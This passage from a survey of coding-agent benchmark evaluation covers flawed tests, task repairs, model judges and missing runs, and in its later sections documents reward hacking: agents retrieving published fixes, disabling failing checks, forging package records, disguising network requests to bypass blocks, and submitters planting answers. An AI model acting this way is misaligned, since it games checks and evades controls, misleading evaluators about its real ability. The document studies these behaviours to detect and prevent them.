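Whether to edit the instruction or the test depends on the requirement. A user might well want a scanner to report "Sample" and not "Sample.app", and one sentence added to the instruction makes that clear. The name of an internal function doesn't matter to the user, so a test that requires it should change. If a test requires wrong behavior, editing the instruction cannot help, because the instruction would have to ask for a bug. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found such a test in a flipt task about an operator that checks whether a value is absent from a list. For the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, the correct answer is "true", but the test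 expects "false".

Instructions are also hard to repair. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes an attempt to repair flawed tasks in SWE-Gym by adding the missing requirements. A repair counted only if two AI models found that it did not give away the solution and the task then passed when audited again. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. On the repaired tasks, a small model passed an average of 2.1 more runs out of eight than before, while its average on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its passes from zero to seven.

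Dropping a task avoids these difficulties, but it can change the mix of easy and hard tasks. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the small model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping every flawed task will therefore remove many that looked very hard and raise the average score even if no system has improved.

The weakness of all these methods is that someone has to decide what counts as a correct solution. Running an alternative fix, as the SWE-Gym team did, proves that the tests reject it, but not that it is reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged test conditions without knowing the verdicts. For 33, both agreed that neither the task description nor the code settled what the test required.

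The way auditors search also influences which errors they find. Most of the 28 defects in ReviveBench were false rejects, and the researchers found many of them when investigating failures. *Veritas* had an AI agent read graders' source code and write solutions designed to expose their weaknesses. Most of the confirmed defects in the six benchmarks it covered made graders too lenient. A benchmark that has been through only one of these kinds of audit may still have many errors of the type the other tends to find.

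### Why counts of defective tasks differ

Three projects worked on the same 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and arrived at very different numbers.

| Project | Tasks | Share of 731 | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 102 | 14% | Tasks refined after public reports and outside audits |
| OpenAI's audit | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% | Tasks that reviewers judged broken |
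| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 480 | 66% | Tasks repaired or dropped |

SWE-Bench Pro Verified is a separate repair from September 2026 by Zheng and colleagues. According to Dan and colleagues, it began with problems that other people had already reported, so its 102 tasks (14% of 731) are not an estimate of how many are defective. Zheng and colleagues tested their refinements with trial runs by models, whereas V2 used engineers. Model runs are cheaper, but a model that remembers the original fix could pass even if the instruction is still incomplete.

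OpenAI counted only tasks that its filter had flagged and whose flaws could make a correct solution fail or an incomplete one pass.

The 66% counts every task with a change to its own files, however small, plus the dropped tasks. It includes 223 tasks where only grading files changed and 21 tasks in the "other" row, such as those whose instructions engineers reworded without fixing any defect. Without these two groups, 236 tasks remain, or 32%, close to OpenAI's estimate. The match is only rough, because some of the 223 changes fixed real grading failures and the two projects may have identified different tasks. Still, most of the gap between 30% and 66% comes from what the projects counted, so the 66% doesn't mean that two thirds of the tasks were broken.

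### Rerun, regrade or reuse

After a repair, old scores may no longer be comparable with new ones, and running every system again is expensive. Terminal-Bench addresses this with version numbers for each task. A number has three parts, and the part that changes determines what happens to earlier runs:

- A change to the first part means that systems must run the task again. This applies when the agent's side of the task changes, for example its instruction, tools or memory limit.
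- A change to the second part means that only the grader changed, so evaluators can regrade the saved work.
- A change to the third part means that the old grades still stand, as after a correction to the documentation.

The benchmark's version number reflects the largest change to any task, but how each task is handled depends only on its own changes. A leaderboard can therefore move to a new version without rerunning every task. Liu and colleagues use a similar rule for ReviveBench. They regrade existing runs if they have fixed only the grader, and run the agents again if they have added information to the specification.

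This rule is why Terminal-Bench 4.0 came so soon after 3.0. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and changed the resource limits. Of the eight, two were too easy to separate current models, two led models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Because the agents' environment had changed, the maintainers could not call the new version 3.1.

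The rule also gives maintainers a practical reason to prefer changing tests over instructions. If they edit an instruction, they have to run every system again, whereas after editing a test they only have to regrade the saved output, which Terminal-Bench has kept since version 3.0.

Reusing old grades is not always safe in the third category. Terminal-Bench includes pinning dependencies in this category, which means fixing a package at one version so that it can't change again. If the package had already changed before some of the old runs, those runs may have failed for that reason, and reusing their grades would preserve the error.

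Regrading can fail too, which leaves a mix of old and new grades. Version 4.1 keeps the 66 tasks, instructions and agent environments of 4.0 and changes only the graders. To move its results to this version, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran the new graders on the saved output of each attempt, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. An attempt kept its 4.0 grade if the new grader could not grade it, or if the grade had changed only because the grader's results vary.

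A score labeled 4.1 can therefore combine grades from two versions. With 66 tasks and three attempts each, every attempt is worth about half a point, so ten attempts with old grades could shift a score by up to five points. The error is largest on tasks where the old grader made the most mistakes, and it can favor one system over another if they kept different numbers of old grades. To judge a small gap between two such scores, a reader would need to know how many attempts kept their old grades, and on which tasks.

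## Can people or model judges grade what tests miss?

Even perfect tests check only how code behaves. A fix for the login bug could reject every empty or missing password but paste the same check into four files when the project already has a function for it. Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, often turn down working code for such reasons. Some evaluators therefore use human reviewers or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A language model, called a judge, usually decides whether the work meets each criterion.

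| Grading method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Tests | Does the code behave correctly in the cases tested? |
| Maintainer review | Would this project accept the change as it stands? |
| Rubric | Does the work meet each criterion on the list? |

### What maintainers made of passing patches

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how far the answers to the first two questions differ. It recruited four active maintainers of SWE-bench Verified projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Without knowing who had written a patch, they either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason.

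The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had merged all of them. METR treats this as noise in the review process and divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Test-based scores don't need this adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

On average, about 56% of the models' patches passed the tests, and the maintainers would have merged about 21%. The adjustment reduces the gap from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. Of the patches that passed the tests, the maintainers turned down more than 60%, or roughly half after the adjustment. The gap was similar when METR lowered the bar to count any passing patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

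The adjustment is approximate. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. It also rests on only 47 human fixes, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That range would put the adjusted gap between about 17 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large even at the low end.

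Maintainers rejected patches for more than style. They could reject a patch because it didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality. The first two are false accepts that better tests could catch, and only the third concerns acceptability. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

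The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the 24 points may not apply to current systems.

### Turning a maintainer's standards into a rubric

Having maintainers review every patch is slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down their standards once, as tasks with grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. A criterion is a blocker if the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it. Other criteria, such as readability, are non-blockers.

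Programs check many of the criteria. Ordinary tests check behavior, commands run the project's build and style checks, and a script can enforce limits on which files a patch changes and how many lines it changes. The tests the agent wrote must fail on the old code, since otherwise they would not detect the bug. A language model judges qualities that are hard to check with a program, such as whether the patch follows the project's conventions.

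In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical, but if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to one place and the rest to another. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the function, so the patch scores zero.

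Another maintainer might have merged that patch. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted. One maintainer's list of blockers is therefore partly a personal view, though a rubric at least applies the same view to every system.

Lu and colleagues also go beyond the minimum check of their graders. Each task's author tries to get a deliberately incomplete solution to pass, then confirms that a valid solution different from the reference does pass. Cognition reports an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but the announcement describes this as fewer false accepts in one place and as fewer false accepts and false rejects in another.

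Artificial Analysis runs its own version, FrontierCode-AA 2.0, with 132 tasks, three runs per task and GPT-6 Luna as the judge. A run scores zero if it fails any blocker and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all, depending on the non-blockers. The average therefore combines how often a system produces mergeable work with how good that work is. A score of 56% could come from a system that passes the blockers in 56% of its runs and meets every other criterion in those runs, or from one that passes the blockers in 80% of its runs and meets none of the other criteria (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). To tell these cases apart, readers also need the pass rate, which Lu and colleagues reported for the original benchmark.

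### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues) uses rubrics to grade three kinds of work: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. On the refactoring tasks, all eight models compared would have scored 60% to 80% on the tests alone. They met the rubric's mandatory criteria about 15 to 40 percentage points less often than they passed the tests. A common fault was adding the new code without removing the old version.

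The questions about codebases have no patch to test, so the judge grades a written answer. One question asks why SimpleLogin, an email service, sometimes delivers replies to the wrong user. A full answer has to identify the cause in the database, trace several replies to show the error happening, and show what happens when a reply matches no contact. GPT-5.4 did the first two thoroughly but never tried the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traced only one reply and earned 0.67 on the rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and earned 0.33. All three answers fail, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion.

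Artificial Analysis gave partial credit for these questions until July 2026, when it switched to the all-or-nothing rule. Partial credit distinguishes a score of 0.67 from one of 0.33, which helps to compare systems that rarely give a complete answer. But it can reward an answer that omits the one thing the user needed, and the score depends on the weight given to each criterion. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), for example, experts weighted three groups of criteria at 50%, 35% and 15%, and other experts might well have chosen different weights.

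The all-or-nothing rule needs no weights, but it magnifies the judge's mistakes. Codebase questions have 10.5 criteria on average. Suppose an answer meets all ten of its criteria, and the judge wrongly rejects each one 2% of the time, independently. The answer then passes only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). If the error rate is 5%, it passes 60% of the time. With partial credit and equal weights, these error rates would lower its score by an average of 2 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

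Artificial Analysis tries to reduce such errors in its version, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA. The judge votes five times on each criterion, and the company reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria to make the verdicts more consistent.

### Do model judges agree with people?

Raghavendra and colleagues compared three model judges with people on 200 verdicts. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, which they chose as their judge. It then graded 30 answers five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria. A judge can repeat the same mistake, so this consistency doesn't show that its verdicts are accurate.

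Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of 18 model judges in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* The coding part has 843 criteria, each paired with the full record of an agent's run and a verdict that people reached after resolving their disagreements. A judge's score is the average of the percentage of met criteria it accepts and the percentage of unmet criteria it rejects, so guessing scores 50. The best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4, and individual human graders averaged 90.5.

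The best judge was about as accurate as a person, but both got roughly one verdict in ten wrong, which would be a serious problem under an all-or-nothing rule. The error rate may be lower on written answers, because the coding records averaged 49,400 tokens and the criteria covered the agent's conduct throughout the run, such as its use of tools. But Peng and colleagues had removed the ambiguous criteria, about 6% of those in their sources, and a rubric that still contains them would be harder to apply.

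They also tested ways to improve or speed up judging. Taking a majority of repeated votes helped, but nearly all the gain came from the first three to five votes, because repetition can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. Adding a second model might help more, since three of the leading judges shared only about a fifth of their errors on coding tasks. Asking a judge to check four or five criteria at once saved money, but on the coding records it made every judge they tried less accurate, often by more than ten points.

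### Changing the judge or the wording

Judges with similar accuracy can differ in strictness. On coding tasks, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Changing the judge can therefore raise or lower every system's score. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-6 Luna as the judge of its codebase questions and reworded criteria at the same time, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Raghavendra and colleagues advise evaluators to use one fixed version of the judge and to compare only scores from the same judge.

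A model judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions, and no single wording suits all judges. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy in judging coding tasks rose by 11.8 points, while Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2.

Irrelevant text in the prompt can change a model judge's verdict. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to pick the better of two pieces of code, then added cues to the prompt without changing the code. On test-writing problems, a distracting cue lowered the accuracy of a GPT-based judge from 77.46% to 62.51%. Outside coding, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the text of a criterion alone predicts the judge's verdict better than chance. This is weaker evidence that wording affects verdicts, because some criteria are harder to meet and a predictor could learn which ones.

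### Should judges replace tests?

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should stop relying on tests taken from a single reference solution, because such tests penalize equally good designs and pass code that works but makes the project harder to maintain. It recommends tests of properties that every correct solution must have, comparisons with several alternative implementations, and rubrics for general rules, such as reusing code instead of duplicating it. It does not propose giving up executable tests.

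Another remedy, which FrontierCode uses for some complex tasks, is to have a language model edit the tests, or the code around them, to fit the names and messages in the agent's solution. The tests then run as usual. This would solve the pylint problem, where a correct fix fails because it has no function named `get_annotation`. But the model could edit too much and hide a real bug.

Good behavioral tests are also hard to write, at least for AI agents. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents a written specification and a reference implementation, and asked them to write checks based on the specification. The checks had to reject a faulty implementation and accept both a correct one and valid alternatives. No agent succeeded on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The agents tended to copy incidental details of the reference into their checks, the same fault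 that Gorinova and colleagues want to eliminate. When the reference was faulty, success rates fell by 19 to 31 points.

The best evidence for keeping executable tests comes from *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper that examined whether a reader can tell that a patch will fail hidden tests. A model judge with a prompt tuned for this task caught 5 of 13 failures without seeing the reference solution. Two teams of engineers also reviewed 36 failing patches mixed with 20 passing ones, spending about five minutes on each patch. One team called three of the 36 incorrect, and the other called four. They rated most of the other failing patches correct or impossible to decide.

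Some of these patches may have been correct, since Shahidi and colleagues treated the test results as correct and an overly strict test can fail a good patch. The engineers also had little time and saw only a title, a summary and the patch. METR's maintainers, who knew their projects well, did find functional faults in patches that had passed the tests. Reviewers and tests seem to catch different errors, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

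Simple automatic checks can catch mistakes that a judge misses. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 attempts by conventional software to combine conflicting edits. The judge accepted none of the attempts that people had labeled unacceptable, but only 64.6% of the acceptable ones. It then graded a different kind of output, attempts by language models, and accepted four of the five that failed an automatic check of the code's structure.

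SWE Atlas and FrontierCode combine the methods by requiring a patch to pass the tests and meet the mandatory criteria. This removes some false accepts, but it adds the judge's false rejects to those of the tests. If the tests wrongly reject 5% of acceptable patches and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, nearly 10% of acceptable patches fail.

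## When does a passing run not count as a solution?

If an agent copies the developers' own fix for the login bug, its patch passes every test and would satisfy any maintainer. Because the patch is correct, evaluators can't detect the copying with better tests or stricter judges. They have to examine how the agent produced the patch.

A run can pass without solving the task in four ways:

- The model remembers the fix from its training data, which is contamination.
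- The agent retrieves the published answer during the run, from the web or from files left in the container.
- The agent affects its own grade, for example by tampering with software that the tests rely on.
- The people who submit the system to a leaderboard alter the benchmark or supply the agent with answers.

Reward hacking usually means earning the grade through retrieval or tampering during the run. Hamin and Edelman call retrieval "solution contamination" in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Solution contamination differs from training data contamination because an agent can look up a fix that appeared after its model's training ended.

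### What the four cases look like

To test whether models had memorized fixes from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about its tasks for up to 15 turns each. From a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix, which makes a Django login function stop early if the username or password is missing. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a third fix from the task's ID. This shows that models from three companies remember some fixes, but not how many points this adds to their scores.

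Memorization helps most when tests have unstated requirements, as in the pylint task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the name from Django's release history.

A clue in the environment can prompt an agent to retrieve an existing solution. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a task about a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the container's copy of jq, which was newer than the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the answer.

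Agents can affect their grade through the patch itself. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed a SWE-bench Verified task by disabling a check that kept failing, even though the issue required fixing the cause. This is also a false accept, so a better test could catch it. Some agents tried to edit the tests, but this didn't work because the grader restores the test files before running them.

Submitters have cheated too, according to Terminal-Bench. One agent, OB-1, had encrypted solutions in its program, and its makers later apologized publicly. Another, Pilot, uploaded each task's tests during setup, which its makers described as an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both from its leaderboard.

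It can be hard to tell whether the submitter or the agent cheated. ForgeCode's harness starts by writing a file of notes for the agent, and in several runs the notes contained solutions. Terminal-Bench concluded that the agent had downloaded these solutions and rescored the runs to zero. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues instead accuse the developer of secretly supplying the answers.

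ForgeCode's submission led Terminal-Bench 2.0 at the time with 81.8%. Stein and colleagues replaced every run that referred to the notes with results from the next-best submission using the same model. The score fell to 71.7%, which would have put ForgeCode in 14th place. But they found exact answers in the notes for only two tasks, together worth about two points, so the ten-point drop may overstate the notes' effect.

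### How much does retrieval change a score?

While developing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published fixes word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, where the fixes were, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are 16% of the 731 tasks.

Agents therefore copy far more often than they need to. Jain's audit for Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, supports this. An AI auditor read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted the network, the score fell by only 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could evidently solve most of the tasks where it had looked up the answer.

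SWE-Bench Pro Verified also compared results with and without leaks. Dan and colleagues report that blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it explains little of the 186. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net loss of 171 passes would lower the pass rate by about 23 percentage points.

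Losses of this size can reorder a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% in the standard setup and Claude Opus 4.6 Max scored 76.3%. In the restricted setup, Composer fell to 71.6%, below Opus 4.6 at 76.1%.

Some evidence suggests that newer models cheat more, but the trend isn't steady. CAISI's 2025 review found successful cheating in only about 0.3% of its SWE-bench Verified logs, though it calls its figures lower bounds, and Jain found much larger losses for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.6. However, when Dan and colleagues left the network open for the newer Opus 5, only 32 of its 642 runs contacted sites that host code.

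How often a model reward hacks also depends on the setup. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from Linux and two other large projects, with no network access or later project history. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, but Opus 4.8 did not, although it had retrieved many fixes in Cursor's audit. Gui's agents could only read the code and propose a plan, whereas Cursor's could edit the code and had a way to reach the web. Jain also notes that attempts became more frequent when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping. A reward hacking rate measured in one setup therefore can't be assumed to hold for the same model in another.

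### Removing the history and closing the network

Benchmark makers often copy a whole project and rewind it to the commit before the fix. Unless they also clean the version history, later commits, including the fix, stay in the container. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports this leak in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual, after others had found it in SWE-Bench Pro.

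Cleaning the history works well against this one route. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) cleaned the history before testing three open-weight models. In one configuration, agents searched the history in 60.9% of runs, and none retrieved a fix. But cleaning only helps if evaluators use the cleaned containers. SWE-bench had fixed the leak before Cursor's audit, but Cursor had older copies, and Opus 4.8 Max searched the history for the fix in 9% of its runs.

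The web is a larger source of leaked solutions. Evaluators can either block certain sites or allow only a short list. If they block only certain sites, agents may find a way around the block. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the nonprofit research institute MIRI.

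Dan and colleagues took the stricter approach and let the agent's container reach only the model's address while the agent works. They also disabled the web tools that some harnesses run outside the container, because blocking the container's network access doesn't affect them. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, but the network blocked it.

### Grading in a fresh container

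When network access is closed, an agent may forge what it cannot download. In the V2 evaluation, Gemini invented or altered records of software packages in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling each forged a version of a package. All of these runs passed when Dan and colleagues graded them in the agent's own container, where the forgeries were still in place, but failed in a fresh container with only the patch applied.

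The fresh container is needed because an agent can change far more than the project's code, and the original grader restored only the test files. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could pass without changing any source code by tampering with a program used by the tests. If the verdicts from the two containers differ, they grade the patch twice more in fresh containers and take the majority of the three, so that one unreliable test does not decide the result.

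This procedure does not remove a forgery that is part of the patch, such as a fake version of a missing library, so Dan and colleagues search patches for signs of forgery. The agent's code also has to run during grading, when it could interfere with the tests. Terminal-Bench 4.1 reduces this risk by running that code in a separate process with limited permissions.

### Does a closed network make the test unrealistic?

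Programmers read documentation and install packages. An agent without network access can do neither, so its score may understate how useful it would be at work. Some tasks also can't run offline. In V2, 32 tasks download packages while the tests run, and without network access the grader can reject correct patches. Dan and colleagues therefore restore access for these tasks after the agent has stopped.

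CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes restricting agents' internet access according to the type of task. In CAISI's logs, agents mostly used the internet to install packages. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, but in cybersecurity evaluations, where agents also had good reasons to consult reference sites, it lets them install packages and visit a list of approved sites.

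Jain's compromise for coding tasks is to allow access only to package registries. The agent can still install packages, but a registry may offer a newer version of the project the agent is supposed to repair. CAISI caught OpenAI's o3 installing such a version and reading the fix in it. Installing all the necessary packages in advance is safer when the benchmark maker can predict what a solution will need.

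Evaluators can also leave the network open and forbid retrieval. Ludwig and colleagues told agents in the prompt to work only from the current code, listed the forbidden sources and warned that any solution using them would be discarded. The table shows pass@1 on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Model | Network open | Network closed | Network open, rule in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
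| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The rule lowered scores about as much as closing the network did. The three models had successfully used material from the web in 28% to 64% of runs before the rule was added, and the judges found no such cases afterwards. This suggests that many agents retrieve answers because they haven't been told not to. But a prompt works only if the model follows it, and Ludwig and colleagues recommend using the rule only in addition to a sealed container.

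For tasks built from published fixes, blocking the agent's network access seems right even though it makes the test somewhat less realistic. In real use, nobody has fixed the bug yet, and an agent that can find the fix online is further from that situation than one with no web access. The argument is weaker for new tasks without a published solution, where the agent would mostly use the network to read documentation.

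### What leaderboards do with a suspicious run

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents open internet access, so it relies on reviewing runs afterwards. Submitters must provide the full record of every passing run, and an AI judge reads each one. A run that involved reward hacking scores zero. If the submitter cheated, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission and decides case by case whether the organization may try again. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings.

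Artificial Analysis gives the same score of zero on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code, follows a more detailed standard: "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." An agent passes if it reads a library's documentation and writes its own solution, or if it searches for the answer, finds nothing and then works it out. An agent that obtains the reference solution or the expected output fails, even if it rewrites the answer in its own words. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reuses the wording of this standard.

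Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule for FrontierCode-AA. A scanner gives zero to any run that opened the original pull request and sends less clear cases, such as a download from a copy of the project, to a judge. The published reward hacking rates for the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable. Rates from research papers differ even more, because Gui and Ludwig and colleagues also count failed attempts.

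Scoring copied fixes as zero also measures something different from blocking network access. If Dan and colleagues had given zero to all 351 runs with copied fixes, the model would have lost 48 points, but only 16 points' worth of results failed to hold up when they blocked GitHub. A zero is fair for a run that showed no ability to solve the task, but it underestimates what the system can do. CAISI advises evaluators to state in the prompt exactly the rules they will enforce, because otherwise the score partly measures how each model interprets an ambiguous rule.

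### How reliable is the judge?

These judges can only take away passes, so they lower a score when they wrongly flag an honest run and leave it too high when they miss cheating. Ludwig and colleagues compared a panel of three model judges with human reviewers on 400 runs. The panel and the reviewers agreed on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut in 87.8% of the runs, and on whether the attempt had succeeded in 82.3%. Under the Artificial Analysis standard, the score depends on whether the attempt succeeded.

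Some design choices make cheating easier to detect. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models each rate their confidence from 1 to 10 that a run involved cheating, and CAISI counts a detection if the average is at least 5. The models also see the intended solution, which made them better at recognizing an unintended one. Cheating by a submitter may be visible only across many runs, so Stein and colleagues group similar runs and have an agent search the groups for a common pattern.

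Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, hosts 1,000 labeled Terminal-Bench 2 runs for testing judges, but only 154 are clean. Even a judge that flagged none of those could have a false-alarm rate of about 2%, which would lower an honest system's score of 80% by more than 1.5 points.

### Memory remains

None of these defences removes memorization, because a model can still use what it learned in training inside the sealed container. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol stops only retrieval. Closing the network may make agents rely more on memory. When Ludwig and colleagues closed it, the share of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next runs in which the judges saw successful use of remembered code rose from 20.7% to 33.9%.

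The rise is uncertain because the judges did worst in this condition. With the network closed and no rule in the prompt, they agreed with the human reviewers about success on only 70% of runs. The judges reported success in 30 of the 100 runs and the reviewers in 24, but both reported it in only 12 of the same runs. A judge can detect memory only if the agent mentions in its reasoning that it recalls the original code. The prompt rule, which forbade recall, brought the figure down to 8.7%, but some agents may have kept recalling the code and stopped mentioning it.

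Evaluators also disagree about whether a remembered fix should count as a solution. Ludwig and colleagues call it a shortcut, while Gui considers it legitimate because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. A score that depends on memory will overstate how well the system does on users' code, because most of their bugs have no published fix to remember. When there is one, the user may not care whether the system remembered it.

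Memorization has to be addressed before the run, through the choice of tasks. In SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI now favors privately written tasks, and the tasks in FrontierCode-AA are not public. Original tasks also help against retrieval. Closing the network lowered the three models' scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points on DeepSWE, whose tasks are original, compared with 9.4 to 12.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

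## Which runs are failures and which are missing?

The methods so far grade finished work, but many runs never get that far because the machine goes down, the model declines the task or the grader crashes. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can speed up scientific programs. Its first version scored 768 runs by eight systems and left another 345 unscored, almost all because a model service or a cloud job had failed.

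An evaluator can give such a run a zero, run the task again or leave the run out. A planned run that ends up without a valid grade is a **missing run**. The choice affects the score because a run given a zero still counts in the denominator, while an omitted run doesn't.

### How a run can end

In a model refusal, the model itself declines the task. In a provider block, separate software, usually a safety classifier, stops the session. An infrastructure error is a fault in the test setup, such as a lost cloud machine.

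| Outcome | Argument for zero | Argument for a rerun | Argument for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | None: it is a pass | None | The task is faulty |
| Wrong answer | The system finished and failed | None | The task is faulty |
| Budget exhausted | The limit is part of the task | A slow host used up the time | No solution fits the limit |
| Agent crash | The harness is part of the system | A passing fault on the host caused it | The harness can't run in this container |
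| Model refusal | The user gets no solution | Refusals can vary between runs | The run doesn't show what the model can do |
| Provider block | The user gets no solution | The classifier may not block the next run | The model never got to finish |
| Infrastructure error | Users of the service would meet the same fault | The fault says nothing about the system | A rerun is impossible |
| Grader error | The agent's changes broke the grader | Regrading the saved work may be enough | The grader can't judge this task |
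| Never started | The agent ignored the task | The setup failed first | A rerun is impossible |

Solved runs count as successes and wrong answers as failures. Rerunning only the wrong answers would give the system a second attempt, and the result would no longer be pass@1. How to treat most other outcomes depends on whether the agent, the task or the machine caused them.

### What the published rules do

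Artificial Analysis scores an attempt as zero if it ends in an error, exceeds the time limit or stops at a safety refusal. However, it reruns attempts blocked by the provider and says this treats them like errors, so it may also rerun other errors before scoring them as zero.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written instructions called skills help agents. Unscored and rate-limited runs were rerun, but 78 of the 9,396 runs in the results still had no score and counted as zero. Of these, 72 had a shell command that exceeded its time limit, five were agent timeouts and one was a grader error. About 51 of the 78 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the OpenHands harness, so counting unscored runs as zero affected 9.8% of that system's runs, compared with 0.8% of all runs.

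Buchanan and colleagues took the opposite approach when they analyzed why agents fail on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They kept only passes, completed wrong answers and agent timeouts. This removed about 27% of the runs, including those with authentication errors and crashed containers. The filter suits a study of agent behavior, but a leaderboard that left out that many runs would be hard to trust.

Two other benchmarks have detailed rules. In AOS-Bench (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), new tasks arrive while the agent is still working on earlier ones. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose agents on 24 kinds of task, three of them in software engineering.

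| Benchmark or study | Time limit reached | Infrastructure error |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Score zero | Score zero |
| SkillsBench | Use a finished run if there is one, otherwise score zero | Rerun, then score zero |
| Accelerate Bench | Grade the work left | Replace the run |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, harness comparison | Grade the work left, rerun once if it fails | Rerun once |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, failure analysis | Grade the work left | Leave out |
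| AOS-Bench | Grade the work left | Leave out or replace |
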